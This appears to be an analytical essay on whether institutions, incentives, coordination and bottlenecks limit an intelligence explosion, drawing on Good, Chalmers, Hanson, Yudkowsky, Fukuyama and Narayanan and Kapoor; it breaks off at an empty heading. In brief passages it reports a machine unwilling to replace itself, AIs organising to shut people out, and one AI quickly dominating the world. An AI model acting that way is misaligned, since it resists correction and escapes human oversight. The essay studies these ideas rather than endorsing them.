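# Institutions, incentives and coordination in technological progress, and whether they limit an intelligence explosion

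## What institutions, incentives and coordination have to do with an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Technology has come from firms, universities, markets and laws, and from very large numbers of people who divide the work between them. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion rests on the idea that invention is the work of a mind, so a cleverer mind invents faster. If institutions and the division of labour explain much of the pace of invention, machine intelligence could grow very quickly while invention lagged well behind, unless AI systems can do without these arrangements or build faster ones of their own.

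### From better machines to faster progress

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

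Good goes from better machines to an explosion in a single sentence, but machines can keep getting better without progress speeding up. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each round of design takes two years. Machines then keep improving by 10% every two years. For progress to speed up, the percentage gains have to grow from round to round or the rounds have to get shorter. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even the repetition of the design process is only implicit in Good's text.

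The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis can fail in several ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may shrink, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after; if the halving continues forever, the total gain is only about 21%. Or intelligence and design ability may be different things. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes this last objection. Chalmers's main example is the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's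 contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he did. If so, invention depends on something besides intelligence, and training, colleagues and funding are obvious candidates.

The length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, varies enormously with what the AI is improving. It is seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for the main stage of a model's training, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ord retells an old thought experiment by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year because they now think twice as fast, then in six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic works only if everything in the round speeds up along with the computers, so it fails if the round includes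 building a factory or waiting for someone's approval.

Good (1962) raised some of these issues in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his famous passage. He expected machines to exchange information so well that they would act as one, whereas human committees are limited to speech, and he presumed that the machines would be organised hierarchically. In a footnote he allowed that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

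### Three terms, and the path from idea to use

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles or organisations that shapes what people do. A drug regulator, for example, requires trials before a firm may sell a medicine, and this requirement remains when the people running the firm or the regulator change. An incentive is anything that rewards or penalises a person, firm or AI system for an action. A patent gives a drug company some years without competitors, which can make an expensive trial worth running. Coordination means dividing work among many, sharing what each learns and combining the results, as when forty hospitals enrol patients under a single protocol and pool their findings.

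Institutions, incentives and coordination all affect how an idea comes into use, but their influence varies by stage. A chemist with an idea for a drug needs a salary, a laboratory and other people's published results. Testing the drug takes coordination between chemists, toxicologists and hospitals, as well as time that nobody controls, because patients' bodies respond at their own pace. To turn the tested drug into a product, a firm needs the regulator's approval, investors and a factory. General use then depends on doctors changing what they prescribe and insurers agreeing to pay. As the drug gets closer to general use, its progress depends on the agreement of more people outside the laboratory.

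An idea for a better way to train AI models takes far fewer steps to put into use. A researcher or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) at an AI company proposes a change, tests it on the company's own chips and builds it into the next model. The company can then use that model to help develop its successor before any customer has used it. Incentives and coordination still matter inside the company, which has to decide who gets the chips and who checks the results. But the company can repeat this process without involving much of the outside world, at least while it has enough chips and money.

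Chalmers's conclusion that an intelligence explosion will happen depends on the absence of what he calls defeaters. These can be motivational, where a system could build a better successor but has too little reason to, or situational, where circumstances get in the way. Setting defeaters aside is a reasonable way to isolate the argument's logic, but it treats incentives and institutions as interruptions to invention. Much of the evidence from the history of technology suggests that invention depends on them.

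### Two questions that need separate answers

Whether institutions, incentives and coordination limit how fast AI improves AI is a separate question from whether they limit how fast the rest of the world's technology improves. They could limit the latter without limiting the former. For example, a company's models could produce a better successor every month while the medicines they design spend years in trials.

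The AI company Anthropic describes both kinds of limit in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Inside the company, its model Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the speed of the whole process because it has not sped up. Anthropic expects slow steps to remain outside the company even if AI development becomes fully automatic. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and it "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

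The two speeds affect each other. AI research depends on chips and electricity from the wider economy, and Anthropic concedes that chip factories and power grids may be the binding limit. In the other direction, a runaway gain in one ability improves others only to the extent that the abilities go together. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. In a November 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith doubts that even a smooth rise in AI capability would produce a smooth rise in economic output. He observes that technologies such as electric power tend to do little for an industry until they cross a threshold of usefulness, after which their contribution comes quickly and soon ends.

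### The research equation

Economists who model the growth of knowledge often start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth of knowledge = δ × (research input)^λ × (knowledge)^φ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge per year. Research input covers the people, AI systems, computing power and equipment at work, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each unit of it is. The two exponents do most of the work. (Ord gives the same equation with 1 − β in place of φ.)

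The exponent λ (lambda) captures how much efficiency is lost when many researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5, where a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Phil Trammell (2026), explains why research differs from ordinary production in this respect. A second bakery with the same ovens and staff doubles the supply of bread, but a second research team may spend the year making the same discoveries as the first, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can split the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

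The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. At φ = 1, a constant research effort keeps knowledge growing by a constant percentage. At φ = 0.5, the same effort adds twice as much per year once knowledge has quadrupled, which is half the original percentage growth. When φ is below zero, the same effort adds less each year as knowledge grows. Thorstad cites economists' estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because firms kept adding money and people. He also cites drug research, where each billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

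The drug figures are weaker evidence about φ than they seem, because regulators demand far more testing than they did in the early 1950s. Part of the decline comes from that testing and would have happened even if good molecules had stayed as easy to find. This problem is general, since the equation has no separate term for institutions and their effects show up in the other terms. A prize for inventors raises the research input, a good system of journals may raise δ or λ, and a new testing requirement lowers δ. Any estimate of λ from human science therefore includes the effects of human habits, such as rival firms keeping secrets and repeating each other's failures, and λ might be quite different for AI researchers.

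AI changes the equation by letting knowledge produce research input. If AI systems do all the research, the input is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them, so better algorithms have the same effect as more researchers. When the number of chips is fixed, this loop is called a software intelligence explosion. Whether it accelerates or fades depends on λ and φ together. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, can continue in either case.

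### Amdahl's law

Adding researchers can speed up research, and so can making individual steps faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the limit on how much faster steps can speed up the whole process. If a share P of a process runs N times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N) times faster. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the formula for computers, with N as the number of processors, but it applies to any sequence of steps.

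Suppose a process takes ten days, and AI can speed up the work that fills nine of them. If AI does that work ten times faster, the nine days shrink to 0.9, and the whole process takes 1.9 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the process runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did it instantly, the remaining day would limit the overall speedup to ten times, however capable AI became. A hundredfold speedup would require eliminating 99% of the original time.

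Thorstad counts this among his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, since one step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow the whole loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which tasks that only humans can do become a growing part of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. The law also assumes that the slow tenth stays as it is, but organisations have good reason to shorten it. Anthropic, for example, responded to its backlog of unread code with an automated reviewer, which the company's own retrospective analysis found would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In one of the growth models surveyed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), explosive growth remains possible despite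 bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

Anyone who argues that a bottleneck would limit an intelligence explosion has to name the step and explain why nobody can shorten it. Waiting for an election or following patients for ten years is a good candidate, but code review looks like a poor one.

### AI as an inventor in December 2026, and four views

AI systems are now very good at solving problems whose answers someone can check. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, in 88 hours. In AI research, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem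 and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Open-ended research is harder for AI systems. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a study in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded their attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they chose hypotheses badly and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

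People who accept all of this still disagree about what comes next. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always come from social organisation, so any explosion would consist of the growth of new societies of people and AI agents. Others think that regulators, factories, elections and habits outside the laboratory will set the pace of change, however fast research moves. Still others expect automated researchers to organise themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, forecasts that each one would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a human researcher. Trammell treats coordination as one of several measurable factors, one that may or may not delay an explosion and that hardly anyone has yet tried to measure.

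## The view that intelligence is a product of social organisation

On the view that intelligence is a product of social organisation, most of what passes for individual intelligence is accumulated culture (the knowledge, tools and habits that people learn from one another) combined with organised cooperation. An engineer can design a bridge because earlier people worked out arithmetic, steelmaking and the theory of loads, and because other people now mine the ore and check the drawings. Without them, the same brain could design very little. People who hold this view therefore think a mind that rewrites itself is the wrong picture of an intelligence explosion, because individual minds were never the main thing that improved.

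The AI researcher François Chollet stated this view in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, he describes brains as modules in civilisation, a much larger cognitive system that has long been improving itself. He adds that people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit their intelligence.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replying to Chollet, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human abilities look almost supernatural from a chimpanzee's position, and that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The second comparison supports the social view, because brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so culture and organisation must account for nearly all of the difference. But a chimpanzee can live among people for years without learning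 that Paris is the capital of France, so culture is useless to a brain that cannot absorb it. A defensible version of the social view has to grant that individual ability comes first, and then claim that society accounts for most of what follows.

### From primate groups to societies of agents

Evans and colleagues, who base a forecast on this view, claim that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group that could process information as a unit, rather than from upgrades to individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this social intelligence into records and procedures that outlast the people who use them. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts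 did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

The primate example is the weakest, because the social brain hypothesis behind it holds that life in groups favoured the evolution of more capable brains, which is an upgrade to individual hardware. Writing and bureaucracy fit the claim much better, since they spread among people whose brains did not change.

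Developers train language models on an enormous record of what people have written to one another, so Evans and colleagues regard the models as human social intelligence in compressed form. They also believe that the newest models reason by simulating a debate. An AI agent that faces a large task can already start copies of itself, give each copy part of the task and combine the results, and each copy can do the same. Because of this, they expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in constantly changing groups. They compare the growth of such a society to that of a city.

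A population of that size would need what they call agent institutions. The usual way to make a model behave well is to have people rate its answers and train it on the ratings. They liken this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it could work for billions of agents. A courtroom, by contrast, depends on defined roles, such as judge and attorney, that stay the same whoever fills them. AI systems could fill comparable roles and check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias. Their main practical recommendation is to put as much effort into these institutions as into the agents themselves.

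### Debates inside a single model

The claim about simulated debate rests on an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to four ordinary chat models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Another language model then searched the chains of thought for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, a switch to another point of view or an open disagreement.

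The reasoning models showed these behaviours far more often. On the same problems, after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its closest non-reasoning relative to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The behaviours were more common on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices in the reasoning model's text, including a sceptical checker, but only one in the non-reasoning model's text.

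A judge that looks for distinct voices might find them where there are none, so Kim and colleagues tested theirs on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched the words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This is a fair check on the judge's ability to tell real people apart, but it cannot show whether the voices in a model's text are separate in a similar sense. Kim and colleagues take no position on that.

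To test whether the conversation helps, they intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. When the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, amplifying this feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Amplifying other, randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but much less.

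In a further experiment they trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and disagreement became more common although the reward did not favour them. They also first trained some models on examples written as dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reward-based training, the dialogue version of one model reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The version of the first model without the initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so in that case the dialogues sped up learning but did not raise the accuracy it finally reached.

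Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, write that conversational structure causally accounts for the reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the direct intervention changed one feature in a small model playing an arithmetic game, while the link to the large models' advantage on the 8,262 problems is statistical. Amplifying the surprise feature also led the model to check its results about six more times per problem, and extra checking would help at Countdown whether or not it is social. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain roughly a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from the debate or from some other effect of the feature.

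The study also poses a problem for those who cite it against the idea of a single self-improving mind, because the whole "society" fits inside one model. If debate improves reasoning and one model can produce that debate, a lone AI system has less need of a society around it.

### Prices, files and language models

Social scientists in an older tradition reached the social view without experiments on AI. Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration, argued that people have far too little mental capacity for the complexity of their surroundings, a condition he called bounded rationality. They therefore settle for options that are good enough, which he called satisficing, and build organisations that divide a problem and direct each member's attention to one part.

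Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in 1945 that knowledge about production is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no central office could collect it all. In a market, prices pass on the part that others need. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and builders on other continents use less copper, though few have heard of the mine.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extend this line of thought to AI in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe markets and bureaucracies as social technologies that rely on coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of reality and discard the rest. Prices and census categories are coarse-grainings. So is a language model, which reduces a vast body of text to statistical patterns that anyone can use by typing a question.

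Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss usually harms some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to bring similar trade-offs, because a statistical model that does well on average does worse in rare or new situations. In their view, greater intelligence would not remove this limit, because any system has to work from summaries of the world.

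Invention is by definition new, so this would be a serious objection to an intelligence explosion if it held for research. In mathematics, the objection is much weaker now that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists other recent results from AI systems, including a machine-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. These problems were neither routine nor well covered in the training data.

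The argument is stronger when nobody can measure how good a decision is. Simon and his co-authors described how the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, with no way to calculate the right balance. Farrell and Shalizi think that much of what organisations do consists of such choices, which people at every level keep revising as they adjust to one another. A research laboratory also faces some of these choices, for instance when it divides its chips between a safe project and a risky one.

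Their account also gives a reason to expect faster progress. Large organisations often overlook useful information they already hold because it is scattered, so that a file in one office would be useful only alongside statistics in another. Language models are good at finding and combining such pieces, which eases the problem that Hayek thought no central office could solve.

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

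The economist Robin Hanson draws a conclusion about speed from the fact that knowledge is scattered. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued over AI in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast and local rise in capability, in which one AI improves itself until, within weeks or even hours, it far exceeds everything else in the world. Hanson mainly doubted that the rise would be local, whereas most critics doubted that it would be fast.

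Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. Engelbart assembled a skilled team and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough for a runaway lead, his team should have had one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights on top of the large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

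Hanson later made the same point with New York. He argued that the city's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the people on it are organised, yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and take over the world. Cities work well when people get a great many details right, and Hanson thinks minds are like that too. Evans and his co-authors use the same comparison to predict an explosion, so the comparison alone is little evidence for or against one.

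Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better tools did not give the team better brains. He argued that people invented farming and science over the last ten thousand years while the machinery of human thought stayed roughly constant, but an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would change how it thinks. He compared this to the difference between spending a bond's interest each year, which gives the same income every year, and reinvesting it, which gives compound growth. He also doubted that AIs would share much of what they learned, because systems with different designs would store knowledge in incompatible forms. Hanson expected shared standards to win, as they usually do in commercial software, and thought that a loner who started from scratch would lose to groups that pooled their improvements.

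Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much growth the scenario requires. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, doubling its capability more than sixty times, or at least once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take years to reach the critical point, and that a rise lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. This large concession on speed makes his position harder to refute from historical growth rates.

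Hanson has since added evidence about innovation in general. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that most innovation consists of many small advances, and that citations to academic papers show no field advancing mainly in big jumps. However, citations are a poor test of this because they measure how much attention a discovery received, not what it made possible. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argues that sudden advances, very general advances and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so a technology with all three features must be rarer still. This argument is weaker if the features tend to occur together, and they may, since a company that made a sudden and very general advance would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret.

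Events since 2008 have partly supported each side. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes that add up, as Hanson would have predicted. Language models also depend on a huge body of human writing, which fits his emphasis on accumulated content. But training on that writing taught single models many different tasks, and Longterm Wiki quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that, on Hanson's view, a model like GPT-3 should not have existed. Hanson had also expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this now looks less likely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the two men's predictions, gives Hanson a slight edge.

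### How many dimensions intelligence has

By November 2026 Hanson was saying that the remaining disagreement was about how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has only a few, an AI that becomes superb at mathematics and coding will quickly learn most other jobs, but if it has many, developers will have to work on each kind of job separately.

Hanson compares AI progress in mathematics and coding to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells mathematical advice to the world. The country would stay poor, because the world needs little such advice and the training helps too little with other work. Choosing the best mathematics students for important jobs might still work well, since people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things easily. But Hanson guesses that cleverer people mostly have better hardware in their brains, rather than a few general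 tricks that an AI could pick up. He therefore expects even a runaway improvement in AI mathematics and coding to take decades to spread through the economy.

This argument concerns the rest of the economy and is much weaker against AI that improves AI. AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding, the areas where Hanson supposes an explosion for the sake of argument. A company could therefore have extremely fast AI research while its models remained mediocre at plumbing or diplomacy. It could then direct that research at the missing skills. Whether it succeeded would depend on how much data and practice each skill requires, and on whether choosing good research questions is a separate skill that training in mathematics doesn't improve.

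### Does a social intelligence have to grow slowly?

People who agree that intelligence is social draw different conclusions about an intelligence explosion. Chollet expects none. Farrell and Shalizi date the singularity to the Industrial Revolution and regard the idea of a future one as a myth from 1990s science fiction, though they decline to forecast. Evans and colleagues believe that a new explosion has already begun. Hanson accepts that machines could make the whole economy grow much faster, and denies only that one project would leave everyone else behind.

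The social view does not by itself imply slow growth. Human societies develop slowly because raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, speech carries little information per minute, and much of what people know dies with them. These limits need not apply to a society of AI agents. A company can start a new copy of an agent as soon as it has a free chip, and the copy begins with everything the original learned in training.

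Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the world's effective computing power for AI by about ten each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it ten billion times, enough to replace each copy of an AI system that can run today with more copies than there are people. Without any growth in spending, they still expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, which would bring a billion-dollar job down to just under a thousand dollars in a decade. They caution that these trends may not last and that more capable models may use up much of the gain. They define superintelligence by comparison with large human organisations and count big collectives of agents among four possible routes to it, so they treat social organisation as a way to get an intelligence explosion.

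AIs might also cooperate better than people do. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that AIs could inspect the source code of their advisers and watch all their investments at once. He worried about an explosion spread over many AIs because they would easily organise to shut people out. Hanson didn't expect AIs to be slow at organising either, and thought that even thoroughly selfish agents could sustain a global economy if they spent somewhat more on policing.

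But a large population does not by itself make a working society. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a million of them may agree on the same mistake. Kim and colleagues draw on studies of human groups that attribute much of a group's advantage to diversity and honest dissent, and it is unclear how much real diversity one set of training data can supply. Developing good institutions also takes trial and error. Agents could try thousands of ways to divide up a coding task in a day because a computer can score the results, but testing a new rule for running hospitals would take as long as it does now.

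Human involvement could also slow an intelligence explosion. The society that Evans and colleagues describe keeps humans in the loop, so every human decision is a possible bottleneck. This would slow hospitals and courts a great deal, but it would slow research inside an AI company only for as long as the company chose to keep humans in the loop.

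## The view that institutions outside the laboratory set the pace

A second view centres on hospitals and courts, where human decisions would slow a society of AI agents the most. People who hold it think the world already has far more good ideas than it uses. They believe that permission, trust and the willingness to reorganise are scarce, and that more intelligence supplies little of these.

The case for this view starts with existing technology that goes unused. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) collects examples. Train drivers on the London Underground earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the gap in their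 incomes in the twentieth century. If that is right, many poor countries could become much richer by making more use of technology that already exists.

### Fukuyama's three levels

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama grants for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects. He doubts that this would raise economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to the 10, 15 or 20% that some people in the AI industry expect. He argues that humanity has more brainpower than ever before, so a shortage of it cannot be what holds growth back. This inference is weak by itself, because humanity also has more electricity than ever before and would still gain from having more. His case therefore depends on the other constraints he names, which operate at three levels.

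The first limit is material. The planet cannot support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and an economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years. Fukuyama expects that China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. This assumes that each dollar of output will keep using similar amounts of these resources, but inventors find ways to reduce those amounts.

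At the second level, designers of physical products have to try an idea, watch it fail and change it. Fukuyama goes too far in claiming that no amount of superintelligence could replace this process with simulation. AlphaFold, an AI system he praises, predicts protein structures that biologists once had to work out by experiment. But AlphaFold was trained on the results of decades of those experiments, and in fields without such a record, someone has to build the thing and test it. Fukuyama later added the example of his new furnace, which was too big for the attic door, so the contractor had to saw a larger opening and then repair the frame. No present robot could have done that job, but robots may become able to as they improve.

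Only the third level, politics, concerns institutions. Fukuyama's example is a city's water supply. An engineer from a leading AI company had told an audience that advanced AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more, unionised water workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews digging up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many places, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who gets in their way.

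In *What AI Hypists Miss*, a March 2026 follow-up in the magazine Persuasion, he names Hyderabad and Dhaka as examples and changes part of the explanation. He writes that residents could pay more but do not trust their governments to spend the money honestly or competently. International development institutions have for years offered to fund water projects, so money is not the main problem. The state has good laws but is too weak to enforce them against the water sellers.

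Several of these groups can stop the project, so a planner has to satisfy all of them, and a concession to one may hurt another. For example, keeping every job at the water authority pleases the union but raises residents' bills. A very capable AI might find a bargain that suits nearly everyone, but the bargain would still depend on promises, and residents who pay up front have little reason to believe that officials will keep theirs. Fukuyama therefore expects AI to help define public problems and, most of all, design solutions, but to help little with implementing them. Residents' lack of trust is a better reason for his view than another he gives, that a language model cannot contact the people involved, because AI agents now send messages and hold conversations.

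A new technology can sometimes avoid the bargain. Mobile phones spread through many countries whose state telephone companies had failed to provide enough landlines, partly because putting up a mast requires fewer people's consent than running a wire to every house. A cheap household purifier might similarly solve some of the water problem, though it would not help a house with no water supply. Fukuyama's example is strong evidence that a better design for the same pipes would change little, but much weaker evidence about inventions that need fewer people to agree.

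### Four stages from a method to a changed workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to do so. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed.

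| Stage | Example from software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: better AI models | Language models that can write code | Research, and lessons that come only from real use |
| Applications: products that use the models | Coding agents | Making the product reliable |
| Adoption: people and firms begin to use the products | Programmers learn which work to hand over | Learning, caution and the cost of mistakes |
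| Adaptation: organisations, laws and norms change | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Agreement among many people |

The gap between the first two stages is widest where mistakes are expensive. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan says he finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a report is only text and a purchase costs money.

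In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, the spread of an invention from first use to general use. A company can now deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they argue that diffusion also requires people to change how they work. Narayanan expects this adaptation to take decades and said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software. He compares it to factories' adoption of electric power. Factories gained little from simply replacing their steam engines and needed about forty years to reorganise around electricity.

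Slow adoption can also slow the first stage, because developers learn from use what to fix. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken some twenty years, because engineers had to test each version on real streets before they could improve it. Medical tools also need testing in real use. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of coding and mathematics, like chess, can be practiced without real-world trials, so this part of the argument applies least to AI research.

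A sufficiently persuasive AI might get the residents, unions and ministers Fukuyama describes to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that chance makes some forecasting error unavoidable and that good human teams are already close to the limit. Even if they are right about persuasion, an AI could help by designing a bargain that serves people's interests, which would not require superhuman persuasion.

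Their position changed somewhat in 2026. The 2025 guide presented the framework as true even if AI came to improve itself. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called it correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still did not expect any milestone inside a laboratory to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the obstacles to using AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they criticise people who name a bottleneck without looking for ways to ease it. Clinical trials take years, for example, but they want to know whether computer simulation and different rules could shorten them.

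### Slow sectors and economic growth

The economist William Baumol noted in the 1960s that an economy's weakest sector can limit the growth of the whole. The Gradient's essay illustrates this with an economy in which people only write articles and construct buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy only doubles. Amdahl's law gives this result if each activity takes half of all working time and people want the two in fixed proportions. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 50.5, so the same people produce 1.98 times as much and spend 99% of their time on construction.

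Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, applied this reasoning to AI on his blog Marginal Revolution in February 2025. He argued that slow sectors that depend on government already make up much of the American economy, and that their share will rise as AI makes other things cheaper. Human decision-makers also matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, how quickly the regulator approved drugs would determine how many new medicines reached patients. Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would make the economy about a fifth larger after forty years than it would otherwise be.

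Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives a similar figure. He estimates that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, compared with 0.8 for information technology and 1.3 for electricity (INSEAD Knowledge, *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, 2025). He thinks AI makes ideas easier to find, but worries that governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly to exploit them. He extrapolated the estimate from earlier technologies, so it is not evidence that AI will resemble them.

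This argument depends on the slow sectors staying slow. If AI also made construction ten times faster in The Gradient's example, the 100 hours of work would take 5.5 hours and the economy would grow eighteenfold. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on why the slowest sectors are slow and whether AI can change that.

### Which obstacles could yield to intelligence

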